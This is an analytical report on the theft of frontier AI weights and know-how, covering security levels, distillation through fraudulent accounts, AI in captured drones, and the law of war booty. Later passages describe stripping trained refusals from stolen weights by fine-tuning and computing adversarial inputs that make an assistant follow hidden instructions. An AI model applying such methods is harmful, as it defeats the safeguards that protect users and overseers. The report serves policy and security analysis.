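On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below it. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people for the rating, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully" at SL3. She thinks stronger protection would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access, which could slow the development of new models.

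ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that both companies replied without disputing the rating. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that government and industry had to work together to protect the most powerful models as a matter of national security. OpenAI said that the security of its models was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

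Anthropic had said something similar in August, in a 186-page risk report. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of that document, describes an appendix on weight security. In it, Anthropic says it designed its protections against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It says the protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown attack methods, and that no leading developer can yet withstand such attackers. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, including a senior member of the research team, so Anthropic's protections, as it describes them, seem to fall a little short of SL3.

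The appendix lists ten controls, including approval by two people before anyone can access the weights, hardware keys, limits on where the company may store the weights in the cloud, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten in the public version without showing which six. The redactions are sensible, since a published weakness is useful to an attacker, but they also prevent outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

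Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because it rents computing power from more and more providers, some with weaker security than others, and because it thinks models are getting better at hacking faster than defenders are improving. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, provides some evidence for the second reason. Single operators ran campaigns against several victims at once, which a year earlier would have taken many skilled people. A Russian-speaking group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rewrite the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its models looking powerful, but the cases are specific. If they are typical, RAND's headcounts from 2024 are out of date, and a gang of ten may now manage some of what the table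 lists as possible only for an agency with 100 people.

### How much a model's size helps the defender

Weights files are large, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data may leave its machines. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 2.1 terabytes. A thief could copy it out in about 4.7 hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 100 gigabytes a day, the same copy takes 21 days. Compression weakens this defence because a smaller file takes less time to send.

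Three weeks is short for an operation that RAND allows a year. The limit mainly gives the developer more time to notice a steady, unexplained flow of data. Having to move a terabyte doesn't by itself deter thieves, either. Anthropic's misuse report describes criminals who took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, and others who went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours. A developer that guards its weights closely should do better than these victims, but the attackers in these cases were criminals, not states.

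RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about limiting how much data can leave a system. Some thought such limits extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both positions make sense, depending on where the limit applies. A token of text takes up roughly four bytes, so a limit of 100 gigabytes a day allows about 25 billion tokens. That is plenty for one group of machines answering questions in text, but it would severely restrict a whole company that also delivers video and moves new models between data centres. The limit is therefore most practical where the weights are kept on machines with a single low-bandwidth connection to the outside. RAND wants hardware to enforce it from SL4 upwards, presumably because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a software limit.

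None of this helps if another copy exists somewhere less secure. RAND lists forgotten or poorly protected copies among its 38 routes.

### The public record of stolen weights

In 2024 RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. The first was Meta's LLaMA, in early 2023. Meta had offered the weights to approved researchers, and someone soon posted them online for anyone to download. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Nobody has tied either leak to a state, and both seem to have come through people the developer had trusted with a copy.

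The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and publicly known cases were still few in late September 2026. newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek account of the December report, points out that the ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic assess how well the companies could resist an attack and do not establish that anyone has taken a model.

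Such a short record is weak evidence that states haven't stolen any weights. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions of this kind last for years before anyone discovers them. The distillation campaigns described below are slight evidence against theft, since Chinese companies that already had Claude's weights would have little reason to collect millions of its answers. But an intelligence service might have a copy that it hasn't shared with them.

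Other losses have stopped short of a leading model's weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models. According to ai.rud.is, they could access one of these, a powerful unreleased model called Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and says that nobody reached the weights. The contractors could query the model while they had access, but they had nothing they could use afterwards.

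The Russian-speaking group with the self-repairing malware targeted companies that supply military drones, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Anthropic says the group then spent several days reverse-engineering the system and recovered its architecture, a list of its hardware parts, the names of suppliers and details of an unannounced product. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking operation associated with the Russian state. Russia was at war at the time, but the method would work just as well in peacetime. The group gained design knowledge much more quickly than Tupolev's engineers did with the B-29, although it would still have to manufacture anything it wanted to copy.

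### Know-how and the people who carry it

A thief may be able to steal a training method without moving any files. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to algorithmic insights, using the same five kinds of attacker. They drew on 20 experts and identified 44 routes an attacker could take, including six added specifically for insights. Most of these six involve watching or talking to people, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an engineer out in conversation, or approaching a former employee.

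The experts were more worried about human intelligence, meaning spying through people, than about any other threat. This includes bribery, blackmail and seduction, as well as placing a candidate in a job at the company. Employees may also give away a method without realising it, in a conference talk or at a party. Even the amateurs at the bottom of the scale could use several routes, because these need only a mistake by the developer, such as an exposed password or a badly configured server.

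At the two lowest levels, protecting insights mostly means standard practice, such as encrypting disks, training staff and telling only the relevant team about sensitive research. At the third level, the company formally divides its secrets into compartments, bans personal devices and external storage from research work, and monitors employees for unusual behaviour. At the fourth, it restricts foreign travel, requires employees to report relationships, makes holidays mandatory (so that a colleague may notice something odd while the employee is away) and encrypts each compartment separately. At the fifth, staff need security clearance, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some employees may live on site.

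Few AI researchers would willingly work under the upper levels. The restrictions would probably also make their work worse, because good ideas in AI often come from combining results in different areas, and strict compartments prevent that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

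OpenAI had adopted some of these measures by July 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that employees could work only on projects they were cleared for. While the company was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved a connection. The company said it was not responding to any particular incident.

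According to The Decoder, China also reportedly advised its AI specialists to avoid the United States and allied countries unless a trip was essential, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly made employees hand in their passports. This suggests that both countries consider researchers worth protecting, though a travel ban also stops them from emigrating.

Many people outside a developer's research staff work with its models. In 2025 and 2026, roughly 50,000 people outside Anthropic rated or tested its models, and only the contracting companies that supplied them had vetted them. They exchanged about 133 million messages with the models over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Few of them would have known anything about training methods. But the contractors who obtained the key to Mythos Preview came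 from companies of this kind, and RAND names suppliers with access to information as a route to both weights and insights.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft of AI know-how for China's benefit. Between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account. The documents described the data centres in which Google trains and runs its models, including Google's own AI chips, the systems built around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one machine.

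Meanwhile Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and he later founded his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage is the more serious charge because it requires that the thief meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

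Ding took information that would help someone build the computing systems used to make AI models, but he took no model. The jury had to decide what he stole and whom he meant to benefit, not whether anyone in China built a working system with it. The case is therefore better evidence that such theft happens than that it helps the recipient.

The case also shows that an insider needs only ordinary employee access, which Ding used to collect documents for nearly a year. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, so a company that met that level should have a reasonable chance of catching someone like him. An engineer who memorised the main ideas and resigned would be much harder to catch, and perhaps impossible to convict. California, where many of the leading developers are based, doesn't let employers stop departing staff from joining a competitor, so a good deal of know-how must move between companies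 legally.

### Distillation on a large scale

An adversary can distill a model through customer accounts, without an intruder or a disloyal employee. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers that ran large networks of accounts.

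That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have in a few weeks. A developer therefore has to find patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of nearly identical questions. Anthropic said it had identified the companies partly from this kind of data. It competed with the companies it accused and was the only party with the full records, so outsiders have had to take its figures largely on trust.

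Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Unlike the holder of a stolen model file, a company that distils can train on the outputs of each new version for as long as it can keep opening accounts.

The campaigns apparently continued. In a report published on 10 September 2026, Anthropic listed distillation among seven kinds of misuse and named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the laboratories it accused, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The only case Anthropic found that involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, was one of distillation. Probably these models' safeguards kept other abusers away, and people who distil are especially keen to use the strongest models.

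### The accusations and China's answer

The companies' complaint began as a dispute over customers breaking terms of use. The White House took it up in April 2026 with a memo on distillation. In September three agencies that deal with foreign spies, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, followed with a joint advisory.

China's reply is that distillation is common practice. This is true of the technique, and DeepSeek has published both its own distillation methods and the resulting models. But Anthropic's complaint is that competitors used false accounts to get around a ban, not that they used distillation. The fact that other companies distill their own models doesn't address this complaint.

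China could argue more convincingly that American developers also trained their models on material without the owners' consent. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This makes it harder for the company to claim moral superiority, but it doesn't make the false accounts legitimate.

It is also easy to overestimate how much of China's progress comes from distillation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using its models to develop R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek had not commented when The Decoder reported on the dispute in July 2025, but that September it told the reviewers of its paper in *Nature* that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its web data might contain text those models had written. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute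 DeepSeek's success partly to distillation from reasoning models, but the distillation DeepSeek has documented used R1 itself as the teacher.

DeepSeek's success also cost more than people often suppose. The company reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but this left out earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Even if some of its training data came from American models, DeepSeek still needed machines and engineers to use that data.

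### How much ability distillation transfers

An early test suggested that a leading model is hard to copy cheaply. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023) trained fairly small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the trained models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the models improved little or not at all unless their training data contained many examples of the same kind of task. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style without most of its knowledge. The researchers concluded that starting with a better base model would help more than collecting more answers.

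DeepSeek got much better results with R1 two years later. It used about 800,000 examples, most of which contained R1's written reasoning, to train smaller models that other developers had published. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved only 47 per cent.

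The two studies don't really conflict. DeepSeek started with a stronger base model and taught it a skill that a teacher can show step by step, in a field where wrong answers are easy to discard. A student can learn a method for solving equations from worked examples, but not a fact that never appears in them. Distillation should therefore transfer reasoning, programming and tool use quite well, and broad knowledge less well. The student may also pick up some of the teacher's character.

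DeepSeek also had an advantage that an outsider lacks, because it could read all of R1's reasoning. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead. With Fable 5, it also began shortening the brief passages that the model writes between steps when working with tools. These passages are useful to anyone training an imitation, and a smaller model now condenses those between 50 and 500 tokens long before the customer sees them.

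Anthropic tested these defences by simulating the theft. According to ai.rud.is, it trained base models on real transcripts and measured how much they improved. The defences clearly reduced the improvement in programming and hacking tasks, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in areas the company considers dangerous. MiniMax alone reportedly collected more than a thousand times that number.

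The experiment is good evidence that distillation works on current models, because the defence could only reduce an improvement that distillation had produced. It also suggests that much of the benefit comes from the intermediate steps, which a developer can hide, shorten or deliberately spoil without changing the final answer. But customers want to see some of this text because it helps them follow and correct the model's work. Anthropic described the defences as not yet highly robust against deliberate attempts to get around them. A fault also made the rewriting less effective on one of its services for a few days after Fable 5's release.

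Better defences against distillation could also make the other routes more attractive. Anthropic warned in its August report that every restriction on customers makes it harder to access a model's abilities without its safeguards, and so makes stealing the weights more worthwhile by comparison. If a company can no longer learn enough from Claude's answers and cannot steal the weights itself, its government might be able to steal them.

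## Capturing military AI in war, and the law

A state at war can get a rival's AI without breaking into a data centre, because some of the rival's weapons carry models across the front line. A strike drone that fails to explode comes down with its computer still on board. Ukraine has recovered such Russian drones since 2025, and Russia has recovered American-made ones that Ukraine flies. The models on these drones are tiny compared with Kimi K3. How much a captor can get from a drone depends mainly on how much of its computing happens on board.

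### What a drone carries

A drone with onboard AI carries cameras and a small computer. The computer stores the model's weights, mission data such as a route and pictures of the terrain, and the software that turns the model's outputs into steering commands. It may also store logs of where the drone flew and what its software detected. A captor could use these logs to find the launch site or to check how the model behaved on real flights.

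If the model's files are unencrypted, the captor can copy them and run the model on an identical computer. Encryption makes this harder, but a drone that flies without an operator has to unlock its own model, so it must carry the key. The owner can keep the key in a tamper-resistant chip, or in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. The training data, the training code and earlier versions of the model normally stay with the owner, because the drone doesn't need them in flight.

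### Two Russian drones that Ukraine took apart

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published its findings on the V2U, a Russian strike drone that could search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025). Its computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module for running AI on small devices, mounted on a Chinese board. United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* also lists a Japanese image sensor and a solid-state drive. An operator could also take over by radio, using a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network.

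Ukraine learned more by comparing drones from different months. V2Us that came down in June and July 2025 had modems, but those from October and November had none, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Without modems, the later drones had no control signal to jam. The recovered software also suggested that Russia was working on a cargo version. The drone's image-recognition network was reportedly YOLOv5, which anyone can download, so Ukrainian engineers would have learned very little from its design. They would have learned more from the weights, which depend on what Russia trained the network to find.

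CSIS also suggests, based on photographs and the drones' behaviour, that V2Us recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, though it says it can't confirm this. Someone with a working copy of the software could test this by running it on pictures of marked and unmarked wings, which is much easier than watching a formation in combat.

The second drone is the Molniya, a cheap aircraft made of foam and plywood. On 6 July 2026, one hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed it to fly to the station, where its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules but no antennas in the Molniyas that had struck the city. The module was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain pictures that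 kept the drone on course and the code that specified its target types. Such code is particularly useful to find because it usually names the categories in plain words, whereas weights are just numbers.

The evidence is stronger for the hardware than for the software. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but the account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's article, notes that the article shows wreckage from two other drones but not from the one that killed the three people.

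A defender who knows what objects a drone is trained to find can disguise them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Russia could respond by training the model on pictures of the disguised tanks. In The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026), researchers at a Ukrainian defence institution say that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can modify a weapon again after two or three. Much of what a captor learns from a single drone will therefore be out of date before the captor can use it.

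Knowledge of the parts stays useful for longer. Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin module to four families of Russian weapons, including a new series of the Shahed drone (Khrystoforov, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, 2025). A method for reading the files on one of these modules may work on the others. The parts also show where components are getting past sanctions. CSIS counted 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems, more than half of them from companies headquartered in the United States.

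### The American Hornet in Russian hands

Russia has had more trouble with the Hornet, a strike drone from an American company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. By May 2026 Russia had enough wreckage to describe the hardware fairly completely. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) draws on the Russian analyses, which cover the drone's two cameras, motor, battery, unusual radio frequencies and programmable self-destruct mode. The examiners found no extra shielding around the satellite antenna, which suggests that the drone uses satellite navigation only as a backup.

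The software seems to have been harder to get. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported in May that Russia had reverse-engineered the hardware but had not obtained the proprietary software that makes the drone effective. But in Newsbash's *Когда посмотрели* (2026), an air-defence commentator says Russian forces made a Hornet land undamaged and found target-selection software that permits attacks on civilian vehicles. In Vesti.ru's *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*, a Russian drone designer says his engineers opened the drone's "brain" and made it fly simulated missions until they understood how it worked.

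No independent source has confirmed either claim, and the one about civilian vehicles is useful to Russia as propaganda. But the simulation is technically plausible, because a drone's computer can't easily distinguish real camera images from artificial ones. A captor that has the software running can therefore run it through thousands of simulated flights.

### When the model stays behind

A captor gets much less from a drone whose software runs elsewhere. For example, the maker of the Orion, a large Russian reconnaissance drone, advertised an AI-assisted workstation on the ground, and the Orions that Ukraine recovered had no advanced computer on board. The Lancet, a Russian drone that dives onto its target, also depends on a ground station in the attacks that CSIS describes. A reconnaissance drone finds possible targets, the ground station selects one, and the Lancet receives the target's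 coordinates and picture. Kyiv Post reports that Ukrainian intelligence identified 62 electronic components in the Lancet and another operator-guided drone, the Scalpel. Such a list is useful for sanctions but reveals little about how the ground station selects a target.

An owner could protect its best models by keeping them in a distant data centre, but its drones would then need a radio link that the adversary can jam. Jamming led Russia to move its V2U drone from relying on a modem to working alone. As an army gets better at cutting drones off from their operators, more drones with models on board are likely to land on its territory.

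### White's argument, step by step

The legal question is what a state may do with such a model once it has one. Samuel White's essay for the Lieber Institute starts from the rule that a state may appropriate the enemy military property it captures. He cites Article 53 of the Hague Regulations, the 1907 code on land warfare, which lets an occupying army take movable state property that may be used for military operations. That article fits an arms depot in an occupied town better than a drone that falls on the captor's own city. White's rule still holds for the drone, but the customary rule on war booty, which lets each side keep the other's military equipment, is a firmer basis for it.

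He then reasons that if a captor may take a drone apart, it may also extract and study the model inside. He says both the hardware and the software are part of a military objective under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. But Article 52 governs what an army may attack, not what it may keep. Experts also disagree about whether data is an "object" in this part of the law. Most of those who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, thought it was not.

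The conclusion does not depend on Article 52. The captor lawfully holds the drive, and Article 24 of the Hague Regulations permits the measures needed to obtain information about the enemy. An army that finds a map in a captured truck may copy it, and there seems to be no reason to treat a file differently. Article 24 would also cover soldiers who use a captured terminal to download models from a server elsewhere, even though they have not captured the server.

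White doesn't work through the harder case of a model that belongs to a private company. The Hornet's software presumably still belongs to its American maker, and the United States isn't fighting Russia. But the drone was Ukrainian military equipment when it came down, so Russia can keep it and study what is inside. Different rules apply to a company's own servers in an occupied city. The Hague Regulations forbid an occupier to confiscate private property, but Article 53 lets it seize privately owned munitions of war if it returns them and settles compensation when peace comes. A targeting model might count as a munition, but an ordinary chatbot almost certainly would not.

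Returning a model would achieve very little, since the occupier can hand back the servers and keep a copy. The company would still have lost exclusive possession of the model, and a rule written for physical property such as rifles and railway wagons gives no guidance on how to value that loss.

White's third step is the most original. Because a captor can retrain a model and reuse it in other weapons, he thinks the captor gains something closer to "institutional experience" than to property. He describes the weights as thousands or even millions of operational decisions in mathematical form. That description overstates what is in the drones Ukraine has examined. A Ukrainian drone expert told Kramer that the drone in Zaporizhzhia had learned to track objects in virtual reality, so its weights would contain little experience of combat. The Molniya's standard homing system follows a moving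 shape that stands out from the background, without recognising types of target. Ukraine could build something similar from free software and its own pictures.

Other Russian systems fit White's description better. CSIS infers that the Lancet's maker has trained its networks on a large amount of material on Ukrainian and Western equipment. Another Russian company offers Mushtra-E, which retrains recognition models on recordings from a unit's own drones and has a field version. A captured Mushtra-E could contain the data and retraining software as well as the models, which would make it a good example of White's claim that seizing servers may yield more than seizing weapons.

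Even where White is right about experience, the law on capture hardly changes. It has never forbidden a captor to learn from what it takes, and the Cold War powers studied each other's aircraft to learn from them. White himself concludes that the existing rules are broad enough. The legal problems are harder when the captor wants to use the model in its own weapon.

### When a retrained model needs a new review

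Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. White asks whether a captured model becomes a new weapon if the captor substantially retrains it before putting it into service. The article's coverage of acquisition and adoption largely answers this, because a captured weapon is new to the captor, and so needs a review, even if the captor changes nothing. The owner's review, if there was one, can't replace the captor's, and the captor is unlikely to have a copy.

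Retraining after that first review is harder to judge. A reasonable test is whether the retraining changes the facts the reviewers relied on, such as what the weapon attacks and how often it mistakes a civilian object for a military one. If Ukraine retrained a Molniya's model to find fuel trucks instead of propane tanks, the weapon would need a new review. Adding winter pictures of the same trucks would probably require only tests to check that the error rate hadn't risen.

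Putting a captured model to a new use can matter as much as changing its weights. Suppose a captor takes a model from a reconnaissance drone, where a person looks at every detection, and puts it in a drone that attacks whatever the model detects. The weights are the same, but a mistake that used to waste an analyst's time can now kill someone, so the captor should review the weapon again.

A system like Mushtra-E could produce new versions faster than lawyers could examine them. Instead of examining every version, reviewers could approve a fixed list of targets and a maximum error rate, and review the system again whenever an update went beyond either. Article 36 doesn't mention such an arrangement, but it doesn't seem to rule one out.

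Russia, Ukraine and China are parties to the Protocol. The United States isn't a party, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy. States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a captor has carried one out.

### The same theft in peacetime

The law of war booty applies only in armed conflict. In peacetime, a state has no comparable right to take a rival's model, but international law doesn't clearly forbid spying either. Rule 32 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* states that peacetime cyber espionage isn't unlawful in itself, though the method used may be. Independent experts wrote the manual at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, and it isn't binding on any government.

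Under that rule, the method of theft can matter more than the value of the model. Most of the experts thought copying data remotely broke no rule of international law, however serious the loss. A few made an exception for extreme cases, such as the theft of nuclear launch codes. But most of the experts thought an agent who entered a data centre abroad and copied the same files onto a portable drive would violate the other state's sovereignty.

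Critics attack this position from opposite sides. The legal scholar Russell Buchan argues in *Cyber Espionage and International Law* (2018) that breaking into systems on another state's territory violates its sovereignty, and that the long history of spying hasn't created an exception. France's defence ministry came close to this view in 2019, when it declared that an unauthorised penetration of French systems may breach sovereignty. The British government thinks the manual is too restrictive. Its attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no specific rule of sovereignty for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. On the British view, a state that only copied weights would probably break no international rule.

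National law is much stricter. Linwei Ding went on trial in San Francisco as an ordinary criminal defendant, and whether international law allowed his conduct would matter little to a court. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. That was a political promise, and it didn't cover theft for military purposes. A government that wanted a rival's model for its armed forces could say the promise didn't apply, even if one of its companies later used the same weights to sell a chatbot.

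## What an acquired AI system is worth

In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote letters warning that the theft of model weights could immediately erode America's lead in AI. Two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, had written to nine AI companies about the same danger that spring. Lu (2026) reports in *中共間諜多招竊取AI技術 美國會促9大AI企業交代防北京滲透措施* that the senators argued China would have a finished product, not merely a blueprint, if a model's weights reached it.

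A stolen model works as soon as the thief has machines to run it, but that doesn't mean the owner's whole lead disappears that day. The thief can run the model for its own ends, remove its safeguards, measure how capable the owner really is, look for weaknesses that the owner's copies share, or use the model to speed up its own AI research. The resources needed range from one server and a few weeks to a large data centre and a research staff.

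### Running the system

A state that has the weights can use the model to write software, translate intercepted messages or search a rival's networks for flaws without the owner seeing its requests. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, says in Luisa Rodriguez's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that the cost of running a stolen model is negligible compared with what its owner spent on training, staff and infrastructure.

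Whether the cost of running the model is negligible depends on how many people use it. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of RAND's 2024 estimate, ten thousand intelligence analysts who each used a million tokens a day would cost their government about $50,000 a day. A hundred million office workers using it at the same rate would cost $500 million a day. These figures are only a rough guide to scale, because the price is out of date and a thief would probably run the model less efficiently than its owner. The thief could probably equip its intelligence services quite soon, but equipping its whole economy would take far more chips than it could quietly buy. DW reports that American curbs on high-end chips have already pushed Chinese companies towards models built on "good enough" technology.

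A state probably couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model. Banerjee points out that Russia, for example, lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. An unreleased model that was better value than anything on sale might be an exception, but he expects its developer would respond by releasing its best model and win the customers back. Selling the weights to another government looks more lucrative, and he can imagine a price above $100 million. But he doubts the buyer would get its money's worth, because it couldn't profit from serving the model either, would learn little about building the next one, and might get something nearly as good for free a few months later.

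*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, suggests that Chinese developers could get around their shortage of chips by distilling a stolen model into smaller ones that need less computing power, as DeepSeek did with its own R1. The captor would first have to run the large model long enough to produce the training examples, and smaller models tend to pick up the original's reasoning better than its broad knowledge. The captor would therefore end up with many copies of a weaker model than the one it stole.

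### Removing the safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters as a second barrier. The filters are separate software, so a captor who takes only the weights doesn't get them. To remove the trained refusals, the captor fine-tunes the model on examples in which it answers such requests. Nevo takes it as established that this works, and concludes that almost nothing stops someone who has the weights from abusing the model. The captor needs engineers who can fine-tune, somewhat more memory than running the model requires, and a modest set of examples.

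Banerjee lists mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as possible uses. How much a state gains from these depends on what it already has. A terrorist group might need a model to explain chemistry, but a government with its own weapons laboratories doesn't. Hacking is probably the exception, because even a large intelligence service has more targets than skilled people, and a model without refusals could work on many targets at once. Fine-tuning mostly uncovers abilities the model already has, so it uncovers less if the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data.

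In a discussion with Rodriguez, Nevo says he thinks a stolen model loses its value for economic competition between countries when the next generation comes out, but not for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one. The model does remain dangerous, but stealing it gives an attacker nothing extra once an equally dangerous model is free to download. Users can also remove the guardrails from open-weight models, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

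In mid-2026, free, open-weight models were still worse at hacking than the best closed models. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out. CAISI still rated it below Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and significantly below the strongest closed American models. But according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year, even though companies were restricting access to their best models.

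### Learning what the owner can really do

Any customer can test a released model, but its refusals can hide its abilities. If a model declines to write an attack on a power grid's software, an outsider can't easily tell whether it could have written one. A captor that has removed the refusals can test this directly. Testing requires only one server and a good set of tests, so it takes far fewer chips than using the model for regular work. The captor can also learn a lot from testing a model that it would never trust with its own secrets.

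The information is worth most when the model is unreleased. A Cipher Brief article, apparently from 2025, warns that Chinese hackers who targeted companies' internal models could end up knowing more about American AI than US national security leaders do. That was a fair worry at the time. It is probably less serious now that some companies tell the government about important findings before publishing them, though outsiders don't know how complete those reports are.

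A captor can also underestimate the system it has acquired, because test scores depend on the software around the model. *How far behind are open models*, a blog post comparing open and closed models, says that outside companies hosting open models sometimes introduce subtle faults that lower the models' scores. Results can vary even without a fault. A commenter on the post notes that CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 79 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while the test's organisers measured it at 85. A captor that had to rebuild the owner's software could easily lose more than six points. A captor can therefore trust a high score more than a low one, which may only reflect its own poor setup.

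Once the owner trains a better model, even good measurements are only a lower bound on what the captor will face.

### Finding weaknesses that the owner's copies share

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will usually make the others fail too. Having the weights makes such inputs much easier to find. Software can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would shift the model's output, keep the most useful change, and repeat this thousands of times. The result might be a paint pattern that stops a drone from recognizing a vehicle, or a string of odd characters in a document that makes an AI assistant follow hidden instructions. Someone who can only send the model questions must search largely by trial and error, and the owner may be monitoring the service.

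The captor needs skilled researchers more than it needs many chips. It also needs a way to get the input to the owner's system. Painting a vehicle is fairly simple, but getting a string of characters into a model on a closed military network is much harder, unless the model reads emails or web pages from outside.

This value can disappear suddenly if the owner retrains the model or adds new filters, and the captor can't rehearse on the real system without revealing the weakness. Military equipment is probably the better target, because armies update models in the field more slowly than a company updates its website.

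### Speeding up the captor's own research

Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model if it speeds up AI research. He imagines that OpenAI has an internal model called GPT-8 that makes its research five times as fast. A country that stole GPT-8 could use it in the same way and might overtake its rivals. He thinks a model that doesn't speed up research may not be worth much to a thief.

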